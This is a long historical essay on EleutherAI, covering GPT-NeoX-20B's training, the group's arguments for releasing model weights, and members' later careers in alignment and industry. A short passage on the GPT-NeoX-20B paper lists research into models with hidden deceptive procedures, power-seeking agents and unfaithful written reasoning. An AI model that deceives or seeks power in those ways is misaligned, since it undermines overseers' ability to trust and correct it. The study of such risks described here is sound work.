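CoreWeave's cluster was finally ready in late 2021, and the group used it to train a model with 20 billion parameters. The cluster had 12 servers with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs each, and every server held one copy of the model. Training took 1,830 hours, or about 11 weeks, and crashed more than once because members forgot to clear the storage before it filled up. They left the progress charts public without telling anyone, to see who would notice, and the first person who did was apparently an anonymous user of the message board 4chan. EleutherAI (2022) announced GPT-NeoX-20B on 2 February but held back the weights for seven days to thank the donors of its computing power. During that week, people could try the model on GooseAI, a service that CoreWeave and a partner ran and had named after the previous year's joke.

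GPT-NeoX-20B beat the largest comparable open model, the 13-billion-parameter FairSeq, on 22 of 32 tests and lost on four. The group also offered partly trained versions to anyone studying how a model changes as it learns, but had received no serious requests by the time of its second retrospective. By the end of 2022, the model was tied for sixth among open models, the largest of which matched GPT-3. All of EleutherAI's early models are much smaller than the open models of late 2026. Open models had already reached about a trillion parameters in 2025, fifty times as many as GPT-NeoX-20B.

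## The argument over whether to release the models, 2021 to early 2022

EleutherAI explained its reasons for giving its models away in a blog post, *Why Release a Large Language Model?* Black and colleagues credit the post to Connor Leahy and date it to 2020, but its list of rival models includes Wu Dao 2.0, a Chinese model from about the start of June 2021. Jack Clark was discussing the group's reasons by 14 June, so the post probably appeared early that month, around the time of GPT-J. EleutherAI therefore published its defence of releasing GPT-Neo more than two months after the model became public.

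In 2019 Leahy had asked readers to refute him. In 2021 EleutherAI acknowledged that people had often raised reasonable safety concerns, but wrote that after long discussion its members were "by now quite certain" that releasing a model like GPT-3 would do more good than harm. Their main argument for the benefit was that safety researchers needed the weights, and they gave several reasons why the harm would be small.

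### What researchers needed

EleutherAI's clearest example of research that needed released models was interpretability, since researchers can't read or change a model's parameters through an API that only exchanges text. Black and colleagues added that many methods for controlling a model or making it more reliable require training it further.

Leahy also made an economic argument for release, telling the Open Source Initiative that training a large model is extremely expensive, while experimenting on a finished one is orders of magnitude cheaper. If one group paid to train a model and released it, academics and independent researchers could afford to experiment on it. Release would also let spammers run a model they could never afford to train.

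The claim about access is sound, but it is a better argument for releasing the planned copy of GPT-3 than for the models EleutherAI had released so far. According to the post, researchers needed large models because some abilities, such as learning from examples in the prompt, hardly appear in small ones. The larger GPT-Neo model was less than twice the size of GPT-2, which anyone could already download.

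Safety researchers' need for the weights also does not mean that everyone should have them. EleutherAI could have sent the files only to researchers who applied, an option the post does not discuss. Vetting would have been difficult, because demand for OpenAI's academic places had been enormous and EleutherAI's volunteers had no staff to check applicants. It would probably also have favoured people with the credentials that most members lacked. Still, a reader could accept everything EleutherAI wrote about interpretability and prefer vetted access to a public download.

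### Whether such a model was dangerous in itself

EleutherAI was confident that models of GPT-3's size could not end the world, because GPT-3 already existed and no malicious AI had taken over. Researchers therefore had a chance to study such models before truly dangerous ones arrived.

The conclusion was right, but a year without catastrophe was weak evidence for it. Suppose there was one chance in 1,000 that GPT-3 was catastrophically dangerous, and an even chance that such a danger would become apparent within a year. A year without incident would lower the estimate only to about one in 2,000. GPT-3 had also spent that year on OpenAI's computers, where the company could cut off anyone who misused it. GPT-3's many remaining errors were a better reason for confidence.

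People kept finding new abilities in GPT-3, however. Nineteen months after the GPT-3 paper, researchers published chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its steps before it answers. This often improves the answer substantially. A model that people were already using turned out to be much more capable than they had thought. The independent researcher Andy Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, treats the discovery as a case study in AI risk and suggests that it may not be possible to evaluate a model's abilities reliably before release.

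This is a serious problem for anyone who publishes weights. A company can restrict a model it runs when somebody discovers a new use for it, but EleutherAI could not restrict models whose weights it had published. Here the new technique made models better at reasoning problems without making them a threat to humanity, and EleutherAI's models were much smaller than GPT-3 anyway. The argument also concerned only catastrophe, so EleutherAI needed other arguments for fraud, spam and propaganda.

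### How much of the harm had already happened

EleutherAI claimed that OpenAI had caused more than 99% of GPT-3's harm by publishing the paper about it. The paper showed that a simple design keeps improving as it grows, so anyone with enough money could build a similar model. Leahy compared this to the atomic bomb, whose only secret, people say, was that it was possible. EleutherAI added that OpenAI itself expected a lead of about six months at best, though the post cites no source for the estimate.

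Nobody calculated EleutherAI's 99% figure. It covers two kinds of harm, and whether it is roughly right depends on which one is meant. It is plausible for acceleration, because a rival laboratory mainly needs to know that a bigger model will repay its cost, and the paper was good evidence of that. But for someone who wants ten thousand fake product reviews, usable weights matter far more than a published method.

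EleutherAI named six large models as proof that well-funded groups were acquiring the technology. One of them, Nvidia's Megatron-LM, dates from 2019, so it cannot have been a response to GPT-3. This suggests that companies would have kept building larger models without OpenAI's example. That makes the trend look harder to stop, but it also means the GPT-3 paper revealed less new information than the 99% claim requires.

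Six months may have been a fair estimate for a rich company, but OpenAI's decision to keep the weights private delayed everyone else by much longer. After 11 months of work, EleutherAI's volunteers had a model a small fraction of the size of GPT-3. Open models as large as GPT-3 had arrived by the time Leahy spoke to the Open Source Initiative in 2022, about two years after the GPT-3 paper.

### Whether anyone could have done it

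EleutherAI argued that if "a bunch of random volunteers on the internet" could build such a model with donated computers, just about anyone could. Leahy made the same point about Russian disinformation, telling the Open Source Initiative that if a few hackers in a cave could do it, the Russian government could certainly buy a supercomputer and do it too.

The argument works for governments but not for "just about anyone". The volunteers had not built a GPT-3, and Google had lent them computing power that few hobbyists could have paid for. Leahy had spent part of 2019 learning how to use it. By his account, only a few dozen people in the world really knew how to build such models when EleutherAI started, all of them inside large corporations, and he compared the skill to alchemy. He had also told VentureBeat in early 2021 that sufficiently large models would be out of reach for smaller actors.

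Black and colleagues held both positions in one paper. They described much of the training of large models as a "folk art" known only to staff at a few private companies when discussing their model's performance. They defended the release by calling the implementation "very fungible", meaning that many groups could produce an adequate version, and pointed to how many had done so. Both statements can be true if nearly all of those groups had money and experienced engineers, but in that case everyone else faced a real barrier.

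EleutherAI was helping to lower that barrier by publishing its data, training code and weights, each of which made the next attempt easier. Its members had benefited in the same way, since they built GPT-NeoX on code that Nvidia and Microsoft had released. Their success depended partly on other people's decisions to release their work, so it is poor evidence that withholding such work is futile.

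### A few dangerous users or many

EleutherAI expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause more than 99% of the damage from language models. Those actors could build or buy their own models, so withholding the weights would mostly hinder researchers.

If 1,000 people and organisations would misuse a language model, EleutherAI's figures imply that ten of them would do 99% of the damage. Keeping the weights from the other 990 would then prevent at most 1% of it. If the top ten did only 60% of the damage, keeping the weights from the rest could prevent up to 40%. EleutherAI gave no data for the 99% figure, so this part of its case was a guess about how the damage would be distributed.

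It also assumed that the most dangerous actors were the best funded. This is likely true of election interference, as Howard had argued about GPT-2, but less so of fraud or harassment, where a patient and skilful person with a good gaming computer might do a lot of harm. A free model can also attract people who would not otherwise have bothered.

Leahy responded to the worry about propaganda by telling VentureBeat that someone who wanted to spread extremist views would find it much cheaper and easier to hire a troll farm, a group of people paid to post under false names. He also thought convincing digital content would keep getting cheaper to produce whether or not EleutherAI released anything. The first argument was reasonable for the models of early 2021, but if the second was right, models would eventually become cheaper than troll farms and the first would no longer hold. By 2022 Leahy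 readily admitted that people might use the models for spam, or for something bad that he had not thought of.

### Secrecy as a defence

EleutherAI's last argument came from computer security, where specialists distrust "security through obscurity", the hope that attackers will not find out how a system works. EleutherAI argued that society was already vulnerable to false information and that withholding one tool would not change that. It called language models "Photoshop for text", as Hugh Zhang had in 2019, and suspected that companies' caution was for show. In its view, a business could sell access to its model, keep the weights and take credit for safety while giving up almost nothing, and troll farms and the recommendation systems that spread disinformation received less attention.

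It was fair to suspect OpenAI's motives for withholding GPT-3's weights, since caution and profit both gave it a reason to do so. But a precaution can be useful even if it is also profitable. Security specialists object to relying on secrecy alone, yet they commonly keep a newly discovered flaw quiet while someone fixes it. EleutherAI would have had a stronger argument if it had asked what anyone was doing during the delay, because the delay had little value if nobody was preparing a fix.

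### The argument that had persuaded Leahy in 2019

Leahy had withheld his copy of GPT-2 because Buck Shlegeris convinced him that developers should respect one another's safety pauses even when a particular model was probably harmless. The 2021 post does not address that reasoning, since all its arguments are about how much harm a model like GPT-3 would do.

The two decisions can be reconciled in several ways. OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3 and had licensed it to Microsoft, so it appeared to be running a business rather than pausing. Several other companies had large models by 2021, so a copy would no longer undermine one cautious developer. Leahy also still wanted laboratories to be able to hold back a truly dangerous system, and expected that somebody would eventually build one. However, Shlegeris had wanted developers to practise withholding models while the models were still harmless,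 and they can't do that if harmless models are exempt.

Members consulted outsiders before the release of GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022. Black and colleagues thanked John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, and Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, for comments on drafts of the paper. This gave people with reasons to object a chance to do so, though commenting on a draft did not mean agreeing to the release.

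### Objections from alignment researchers

Some alignment researchers asked Leahy why he did not just use GPT-2. They thought the interesting properties of large models probably existed in smaller ones too, and challenged him to name three experiments he would run with exactly the model he wanted to build.

Leahy replied in a 2022 interview that he could have named three, but that this missed the point. He wanted people to study these models very closely, and said that most of what he knew came from building and running them. Exploring something unfamiliar without a hypothesis is a respectable way to begin a science, and nobody had predicted from GPT-2 exactly what GPT-3 could do. But members would have learned most of what Leahy described even if they had trained the models without releasing them. His answer would also justify releasing a model of any size, so it does not help decide whether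 to release a particular one.

Another complaint was that EleutherAI drew attention to scaling. Leahy said this criticism came from hindsight. According to him, people at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind had all understood what GPT-3 meant and very quickly worked out how to build such models, while the alignment community had failed to notice. He may well have been right about those laboratories, but his reply does not cover the students and small companies who could take such a model apart for the first time with GPT-Neo. Their enthusiasm had surprised EleutherAI's own members.

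In 2022 Hobbhahn and Räuker, two writers on AI safety, placed disagreements like this on a spectrum from people who oppose anything that speeds up AI to people who want AI as soon as possible. In between, some accept a little acceleration as a side effect of safety research, and others want safety-minded groups to lead the field so that they can control who gets the technology. EleutherAI was closest to those who accept a little acceleration. Hobbhahn and Räuker rejected the wish to accelerate everything but did not think any of the other positions was clearly best. They thought the harder alignment is and the sooner transformative AI arrives, the stronger the case against any acceleration.

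Leahy expected human-level AI quite soon, and this forecast strengthened both sides of the argument, so it could not settle the question. If he was right, each lost month would matter, but the first dangerous systems would also be more likely to resemble GPT-3, which would make research on such models more useful.

Hobbhahn and Räuker also likened building stronger models for testing safety methods to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a virus more dangerous in order to study it. The comparison does not fit EleutherAI well, because the models it made available to anyone were weaker than some that already existed.

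Hobbhahn and Räuker's estimate of the size of the safety field is more relevant. They searched for research papers from 2021 and found 533 with keywords related to AI safety, against 35,000 to 47,000 on AI and machine learning as a whole. They admitted that this method was crude. Taken at face value, the estimate means that if all researchers were equally likely to use EleutherAI's models, the group would have helped roughly 65 to 90 other researchers for every safety researcher.

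An EleutherAI member replied in a comment on Hobbhahn and Räuker's article that the group's models were so far behind the frontier that they contributed very little to progress towards AGI. The member also saw a significant chance that any alignment research likely to work on AGI required access to large language models. The member thought the best outcome would be a new technique, found with EleutherAI's models, that still worked on superhuman ones. Someone replied that researchers who do not care about safety could benefit from access too.

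One can answer that reply by arguing that the two groups gain unequal amounts. A capabilities researcher at a large company already has a better model, while a safety researcher outside such companies may have none. This argument is convincing for the large companies. But outside them, many more people wanted to make AI more capable than wanted to make it safe, and both groups would download the best model they could get.

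Researchers in AI ethics had also objected to the energy needed to train large models. When VentureBeat asked Leahy about this, he called it a "red herring" and said that training used much less energy than a single transatlantic flight to present a paper about AI's carbon emissions. Black and colleagues later found that developing and training GPT-NeoX-20B took 66 megawatt-hours and emitted nearly 32 metric tons of carbon dioxide, which they equated to 35 return flights between New York and San Francisco. If Leahy meant one passenger's share of a flight, his estimate was far too low, especially since he was talking about a model almost nine times as large. But training produces these emissions whether or not anyone publishes the weights, and publishing them can save other groups the energy of training their own models.

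### The case in the GPT-NeoX-20B paper

Black and colleagues made a fuller and more careful case for release in February 2022. They believed that transformative AI was approaching and would cause catastrophic damage if its goals conflicted with human values. They thought the first such systems might work much like GPT-3, so studying how to align AI built with present methods was worthwhile. Few people could do that research, because only large organisations had the latest models and they employed far more capabilities researchers than alignment researchers. Since halting capabilities work seemed impossible, they argued that people should do work that advanced alignment more than capabilities.

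The GPT-NeoX-20B paper acknowledged that releasing the model might speed up capabilities research and leave less time to solve alignment. It predicted that the effect would be small because the organisations pushing capabilities hardest had much better models, the largest with 530 billion parameters, more than 26 times as many as GPT-NeoX-20B. It also argued, as the 2021 post had, that the most important discovery was that scaling worked at all, and that everyone now knew this.

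The paper also answered the demand for experiments, with a list of five research directions:

- **Interpretability.** Researchers could look inside a model for deceptive or faulty procedures before these cause any visible failure.
- **Reward models.** They could test whether a model that has learned about human values from text can score another AI's behaviour, as Leo Gao had proposed.
- **Reasoning in plain language.** They could have a model write out its steps so that people can check them. The written steps may have little to do with how the model really reached its answer, as Black and colleagues warned.
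- **Simulated agents.** Given a story about a character with a goal, a model can predict what the character would do next. Researchers could test whether such a character is less inclined to seek power than an AI trained directly to reach the goal.
- **Help with alignment research.** A model could suggest ideas or draft papers for people to review, although the same help would be available to capabilities researchers.

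Interpretability research requires a model's weights, and work on reward models often does too, because it may involve further training. Researchers could do much of the other alignment work through an API, and Black and colleagues conceded that API access is enough for some projects. For those projects, OpenAI's waiting list was a bigger problem than its refusal to publish GPT-3's weights.

Two parts of the case for release are also hard to reconcile. Black and colleagues wanted researchers to have models "as close to the cutting edge as possible", but considered GPT-NeoX-20B safe to release because it was well behind the cutting edge. A model could meet both conditions if it was large enough to have interesting abilities and too outdated to be useful to the leading companies, as GPT-NeoX-20B arguably was. But it was also the largest model of its kind that anyone could download, so it was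 the cutting edge for people outside those companies.

Their rule, to advance alignment more than capabilities, requires measuring both in a common unit, such as time. By that measure, a release would be worthwhile if it brought a solution to alignment forward by more months than it brought dangerous AI forward. Black and colleagues estimated neither number, and it is hard to see how they could have. They did admit how much depended on judgment, writing that their argument "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release".

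### What members would not release

Leahy often complained that people took EleutherAI for a group that wanted everything to be public. The 2021 post did rule out releasing a quadrillion-parameter model, because no one could know what it might do. This was an easy promise to make, since such a model would have about 5,700 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and nobody was close to training one. The post gave no rule for models between those two sizes.

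In 2022 Leahy described a tighter limit, saying that EleutherAI would not release a model that surpassed the best in existence. Everything the group had released met this condition easily. No one knows whether members would have kept to it, because they never had enough hardware to train such a model.

Leahy explained the policy to the Open Source Initiative by comparing AI to electricity. People had once feared electricity, and he was glad the optimists had won that debate. But he said a person could like electricity without liking nuclear weapons, which also use it. He thought the optimists had a somewhat stronger case about the language models of the time, and that each new technology needed its own decision.

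In the same interview he rejected the idea that scientists have no responsibility for what others do with their work, but admitted that in his heart he just wanted to "build all the things". He was drawn to both sides of EleutherAI's culture and settled on case-by-case judgment as a compromise. The weakness of this compromise is that somebody has to judge each case, and members had published GPT-Neo largely by default.

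### The discoveries they kept quiet

In 2022 Leahy said that EleutherAI had discovered at least two advances in capabilities before anyone else in the world and had kept them secret. He named only chain-of-thought prompting, which leads a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. For example, a model that has to answer at once may miscount the pens left when someone buys three boxes of 12 and gives away seven. It is more likely to be right if it first writes that three boxes hold 36 pens, and then that 36 minus 7 is 29, because each step becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one.

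Some evidence supports Leahy's account. He said the group later published the idea, and in 2021 Gao, Stella Biderman and two other members wrote a post on EleutherAI's blog about "factored cognition", or breaking a problem into smaller ones. Black and colleagues cited the post among works on having a model split problems into steps or write an internal monologue. Members were therefore working on something closely related before the best-known paper on chain-of-thought prompting appeared in January 2022. Leahy also believed he had shown a draft to Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who might be able to confirm the story, but no public confirmation seems to exist.

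The claim to have been first is harder to accept. Other people trace the technique to a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used GPT-3, and say it took a few years to become widely known. A sceptic replied that AI companies had discussed the idea many times, and that it became popular once models were good enough to benefit from it. If the sceptic is right, EleutherAI's silence delayed very little. Leahy did not name the other discovery, so nobody outside the group can check it.

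It is also unclear how anyone could keep a secret on a server that Phang and colleagues described as public by default. Members could have used private messages, as Shawn Presser and a colleague did during the making of the Pile. Or Leahy may have meant discretion more than secrecy. An idea that nobody announces can go unnoticed in a busy chat log. Elsewhere in 2022, Leahy praised members for not promoting every interesting discovery, and conceded that there were obvious limits to containing information in such an open place.

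Keeping quiet about a prompting technique was consistent with the group's view of GPT-3. If most of the harm comes from learning that something is possible, publishing a one-sentence idea is riskier than publishing the weights of a second-rate model. The secrecy was less consistent with the group's scorn for security through obscurity. By 2022 Leahy wanted more control than he had on the server. EleutherAI joked in its second retrospective that he had founded his company, Conjecture, partly so he could legally force employees not to share "infohazards" (information that is dangerous to spread).

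### Opinions on the server

EleutherAI warned that the 2021 post did not represent everything its members believed. The best documented view by far is Leahy's, that these particular models should be public mainly because safety researchers needed them. Black and colleagues made this the official argument for releasing GPT-NeoX-20B in a paper that 17 people signed, including Horace He, whose published reflections the year before had not mentioned safety. Their signatures do not prove that they all agreed with every paragraph.

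Other members wrote as if openness needed no special justification. Biderman announced the CoreWeave agreement in one of the few dated messages from anyone but Leahy, and gave no safety reason for publishing the weights. Phang and colleagues wrote that early members wanted a model as capable as GPT-3 to be available for public "use, study, and scrutiny", partly so that its dangers would not stay hidden. Biderman and Gao co-wrote both that paper and the one on GPT-NeoX-20B, so the same people could give either reason, depending on the occasion.

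Leahy also said that several groups loosely associated with EleutherAI believed everything should be public all the time, and that he strongly disagreed with them. He did not name the groups. The belief was evidently common enough among EleutherAI's associates that he felt he had to keep rejecting it.

There is almost no public record of opposition to the releases from inside the server, and the published accounts do not seem to name any member who argued against GPT-Neo or GPT-J before its release. The 2021 post acknowledged repeated concerns without saying who had raised them. According to the second retrospective, members began training GPT-NeoX-20B "without any dissenting responses at the time", but this followed a final check that everything was ready, not a debate about whether the model should exist. Gao's doubts in June 2021 were about writing on scaling, not about releasing a model.

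The available sources may understate how much members disagreed. Only people who join the server can search its history, and pseudonyms make it hard to connect old messages with later statements. AI_WAIFU, for example, was Curtis Huebner, according to EleutherAI's *The View from 30,000 Feet*. Members who thought the project was reckless were also more likely to leave than to contribute to an anniversary post. Anyone who objected in March 2021 would probably have left a few lines in a chat channel, while the people who favoured release wrote the papers and gave the interviews.

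## Where the early members went, 2021 to 2026

When EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022, two of its three founders were already setting up a company. Over the following year, many of the server's other leaders took paid jobs elsewhere. Some went into alignment research, and others joined companies that were making models more capable or releasing them for free. A few stayed and turned the server into a research institute.

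### Why people left

EleutherAI relied on unpaid work for its first two years, and even its leaders had other jobs. *Connor Leahy (EleutherAI/GPT-J) interview transcripts* lists a January 2021 interview, from three weeks after the Pile paper appeared, that introduced Leahy as a researcher at the German AI company Aleph Alpha.

Leahy said in 2022 that volunteers had been easier to motivate during the pandemic, when they had almost nothing else to do. Once they had jobs and social lives again, few wanted to spend two hours after work hunting for a race condition, a bug that appears only when parts of a program run in a particular order. Members often left bugs unfixed and data uncollected because nobody found the work fun, which was a serious handicap for a group that trained large models. When Sid Black announced GPT-NeoX-20B, he listed "aggressively boring debugging" among what had taken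 up the previous year.

Within two years, several of the volunteers had also become employable because they had learned the rare skill of training large language models. EleutherAI admitted in its second retrospective that it was teaching people skills worth "hundreds of thousands of dollars per year" and then asking them to work for free. Stella Biderman turned down offers from language model companies because she wanted to keep working on open-source AI.

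People had come to the server because interesting research was happening there, so when the leaders left, others followed the research elsewhere and the server became even quieter. EleutherAI called April to July 2022 its "identity crisis", and members sometimes wondered whether the group was over. The only major project it led in that period was a paper about VQGAN-CLIP, a program for making pictures from written descriptions that members had released in spring 2021. By the members' own count, people had used the program a billion times before the paper was written.

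Leahy gave a more cheerful account in April 2022, in the LessWrong discussion under *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup*, which announced his new company. He wrote that EleutherAI's progress "doesn't seem to be slowing down" and that he and Black still helped to moderate the server and choose projects. The lull was just starting when he wrote this, and he had an obvious reason to reassure people. He also conceded that releasing larger models was no longer a priority for the two of them, and that Black, the technical lead for that work, had much less time. The plan to build a free model as large as GPT-3 therefore faded when its leaders changed jobs, without anyone deciding that such a model would be too dangerous.

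These reasons are all practical and come from people who stayed on good terms with the group. Nobody seems to have said publicly that they left because EleutherAI released too much or too little. Leahy came closest when he wrote that dangerous ideas had been hard to handle in such an open community. His new company adopted a policy of not publishing by default.

### The early cohort

The table lists the fifteen people named as authors on the Pile, GPT-Neo or GPT-J, with the first move each made after those projects and their latest known post. Using a fixed list makes it harder to choose members selectively, since five hand-picked members could make EleutherAI look like either a school for alignment researchers or a recruiting ground for AI companies.

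"Not found" means a search found no reliable source. "Not checked" means nobody looked up the person's later career for this table, so it is not evidence that they left AI.

| Member | First move | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|
| Connor Leahy | Co-founder and chief executive of Conjecture, March 2022 | US director of ControlAI, from March 2026 |
| Sid Black | Co-founder of Conjecture, March 2022 | Researcher at the UK AI Security Institute |
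| Leo Gao | Alignment research at OpenAI, by mid-2022 | OpenAI's interpretability team (date uncertain) |
| Ben Wang | Language-model research at OpenAI, by mid-2022 | Not found |
| Stella Biderman | Executive director of the EleutherAI institute, early 2023 | EleutherAI (July 2025) |
| Jason Phang | Still on EleutherAI projects in late 2022 | Not checked |
| Aran Komatsuzaki | Still on EleutherAI projects in late 2022 | Not checked |
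| Laurence Golding, Travis Hoppe, Charles Foster, Horace He, Anish Thite, Noa Nabeshima, Shawn Presser, Phil Wang | Not checked | Not checked |

The table is far more complete for leaders than for everyone else. Hoppe, Foster and Golding, for example, prepared much of the Pile, and information about their later careers could change the overall pattern considerably. Some of the eight people in the last row stayed involved for a while. Golding and He co-wrote the GPT-NeoX-20B paper in 2022. Phil Wang and another programmer, Eric Alcaide, worked on an open copy of AlphaFold2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. According to EleutherAI, that work grew into OpenBioML, a separate Discord community for open-source AI in biology.

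The list also leaves out people who mattered to the server, because it includes only those who wrote code or prepared data for three early projects. Curtis Huebner, who spent much of his time there discussing alignment, is not on it, and neither is Shivanshu Purohit, who later helped run the institute. It also omits the people who worked on images instead of text, many of whom went to the same company.

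### Conjecture and other safety work

Leahy had considered founding a company soon after the server started, but put the idea aside to concentrate on open source. He took it up again in September or October 2021, when Nat Friedman, then the chief executive of GitHub, wrote that he loved EleutherAI's work and asked how he could help. Friedman gave the group money. He was also in Germany, where Leahy lived, and over coffee he asked whether Leahy had considered starting a company. Leahy then travelled to the San Francisco Bay Area to meet friends of Friedman's and organisations that might fund work on AI risk.

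The result was Conjecture, an alignment company in London that began work in March 2022. Leahy, Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it, and most of its first employees came from EleutherAI. In its public announcement on 8 April, Conjecture (2022) named among its investors Friedman, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, and the brothers Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. EleutherAI's reputation for giving models away had attracted Friedman, and it helped Leahy raise money for a company that would not release its models by default.

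Conjecture's founders made it a business because they thought investors' money would let them grow quickly and offer researchers several years of security. They hoped to sell products based on existing models, without making the most advanced models stronger, but had not chosen a product when they launched. They kept most of the votes and complete control of the board so that investors could not redirect the company. Leahy was now offering salaries competitive with those of the largest technology firms, which solved the problem he had complained about on the server, that it was hard to get people to do dull work without pay.

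EleutherAI reported that Conjecture grew from three founders and five employees to 18 full-time staff by the end of 2022. Much of its early research was on interpretability, including polysemanticity, which is when a single unit inside a network responds to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, so researchers cannot simply label what it does. Conjecture also ran Refine, a programme to help newcomers develop their own approaches to alignment. A retrospective by its organiser, Adam Shimi, suggests that Refine did not achieve its goals.

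In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI, a non-profit he had advised, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI. ControlAI calls him its US director, which is more likely to be right than "executive director", the title Democracy Now! used in an August 2026 interview. He had moved from building language models to studying how to make them safe, and then to lobbying politicians to stop the most powerful ones.

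Black had joined the UK government's AI Safety Institute. MATS's *Sid Black*, a biography published by a training programme for alignment researchers, describes him as a research scientist there who built tests of how well AI agents can act without human help and what risks this creates. The biography uses the institute's old name, which the government changed to the AI Security Institute in February 2025, so Black probably left Conjecture at least a year before it began to close. The institute's staff page, AISI's *Sid Black*, lists him as a research engineer.

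Black's newer work is closer to what he did on the server, and his team's working habits resemble those of EleutherAI's volunteers. By June 2026 he was posting work from the institute's Model Transparency team on LessWrong. One post presents vLLM-Lens, a tool for examining and altering what happens inside a language model while it runs. The team measured it as 8 to 44 times faster than the alternatives on a single graphics chip. Another reports experiments on two open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The team did most of the experiments in two or three days at an office hackathon, and warned readers that an AI had written much of the code.

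Leo Gao moved into safety work more directly, by joining OpenAI, the company whose work the volunteers had set out to copy. According to EleutherAI, Gao went there to continue an existing alignment research agenda and still took part in alignment discussions on the server. Gao later worked on OpenAI's interpretability team, and had already proposed in 2021 using interpretability tools to find human values inside a language model. At OpenAI, employees could study models far larger than any EleutherAI had trained.

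### Ben Wang and general model research

Ben Wang, who had written the code for GPT-J, also joined OpenAI, but he went to do research on language models in general and help make powerful ones, while Gao went to study how to align them. Sorting early members by employer would hide this difference.

LLMpeople's *Ben Wang*, an entry in an online directory of AI researchers, reports that OpenAI credited Wang as the attention architecture lead for GPT-4's long context, the ability to take more text into account at once. The directory is a weak source for Wang's biography, since it says the OpenAI job began in 2021, while EleutherAI's retrospective mentions the move among the departures of mid-2022. The reported credit is more credible because the entry refers to a specific item in OpenAI's own list, and the work fits what Wang had done on GPT-J.

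If the credit is right, EleutherAI contributed to a leading company's progress in a way that people arguing over its releases mostly overlooked. Members had defended publishing their models by pointing out that the largest companies already had better ones. This was true, but those companies were still short of people who could build them. OpenAI had no use for GPT-J, but it hired Wang, who had written the model's code. Someone worried about acceleration should therefore consider the training that volunteers received as well as the files they published. Wang might have joined OpenAI anyway, since a student who could write such code would soon have been noticed.

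### Companies that gave models away

Louis Castricato left to work on a technique that is hard to classify as either alignment or capabilities research. By late 2021 he had finished a project on preference learning, which means teaching a program what people like, and was finding a single Discord channel too small. OpenAI had recently trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, and Castricato noticed that nobody in open source was trying this. In spring 2022 he started CarperAI to try it.

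The technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare several answers from a language model and say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Training then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. For instance, if people consistently prefer polite answers that address the question, the model gives more of them.

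CarperAI wanted universities and companies of every size to be able to use RLHF. Within eight months it had 13 full-time staff and more than 40 volunteers, and had released two software libraries, including trlX, for RLHF. RLHF counts as alignment research in the sense that it brings a model's behaviour closer to what people want, but it also makes the model much more useful, which gives companies a commercial reason to adopt it. Leahy said in 2022 that a model that is better at doing what people ask is almost always a stronger model. He was sceptical that RLHF would solve the alignment problem, and in 2023 compared its effect to a smiling mask on a system that remained alien underneath.

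The people who generated images were probably the largest group to leave. Their best-known member was Katherine Crowson, who posted as RiversHaveWings. On 19 July 2021, OpenAI released models that could generate images. According to EleutherAI, OpenAI was willing to release them only because they could not produce anything outside the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Within six days, Crowson had found a way to make the models draw almost anything.

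The diffusion models started from random noise and removed a little of it at each step until a picture appeared. Crowson combined them with CLIP, another OpenAI model, which scores how well a picture matches a caption. At every step, Crowson's program adjusted the unfinished picture to raise its CLIP score for the user's caption. The results were clearly worse than those of DALL-E, OpenAI's own system for turning text into pictures, but an artist could make them in a web browser, without anyone spending millions of dollars on training. The project was an inventive example of hacker culture. It also showed the risk of releasing a model on the grounds that it can do only one harmless thing, because Crowson had removed that limit by adding a second model that was already public.

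Stability AI, the London company that released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, hired most of the server's members with experience in image generation. It let them keep publishing their work, and Crowson continued to collaborate with people at EleutherAI. Image research still gradually moved off the server, though the company did not want to keep it secret. Paid open-source work attracted members as strongly as paid alignment research did.

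Other members began working for businesses that sold access to EleutherAI's models. Wes Brown, an engineer with experience of supercomputers and networks, was looking for a program that could tell stories when he came across GPT-Neo. He got its larger version running on a Jetson, a small Nvidia computer meant for devices such as robots. Through this he met the people at Anlatan, whose product NovelAI used EleutherAI's models to help customers write fiction, and began programming for them. He then helped connect the chips that CoreWeave was assembling for GPT-NeoX-20B. Later he designed the system behind goose.ai, through which Anlatan and CoreWeave sold the use of such models. Brown described this as a career change into machine-learning infrastructure, without mentioning alignment.

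Tanishq Abraham founded MedARC, which applied large models to medicine. EleutherAI listed MedARC, Conjecture and CarperAI as the three organisations that groups of its researchers had left to start. Of the three, only Conjecture was founded mainly because of the danger from advanced AI.

### The people who stayed

Biderman spent the summer of 2022 working out how to save EleutherAI. Like Leahy, she had concluded that it was too chaotic and could not keep skilled people without paying them, but she wanted to repair it instead of starting again elsewhere. She thought the first task was to restart research on the server, because people came there to watch researchers at work and talk to them.

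Biderman therefore opened a channel for her Pythia project and persuaded Komatsuzaki and Crowson to run their current projects on the server too. She also helped past and present contributors find money to work on EleutherAI part-time. Stability AI, which had hired away the server's image researchers, helped revive the server by providing much of this support.

Pythia is a family of language models, from 19 million to 13 billion parameters, that lets researchers compare the same model at many points in its training. Biderman, Purohit and Hailey Schoelkopf, a newer member, released it on 16 December 2022, and two papers cited it within a week. The partly trained versions of GPT-NeoX-20B, available only on request, had not attracted similar interest, so publishing the files directly evidently helped.

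Alignment research recovered more slowly, because the people who cared most about it had been among the first to leave. EleutherAI wrote that so many of its alignment researchers had left for Conjecture and OpenAI that it was "not in a good position" to do such work outside interpretability. Some interpretability projects suffered too. In early 2022 Biderman and two others had developed the Tuned Lens, a method for reading what a model would predict if it stopped partway through its layers. The project stalled because one of them, Igor Ostrovsky, left to start a company and the others were busy. A newcomer, Nora Belrose, later took it over. As members moved into alignment careers, the people best able to interest the server's newcomers in the subject were now working elsewhere.

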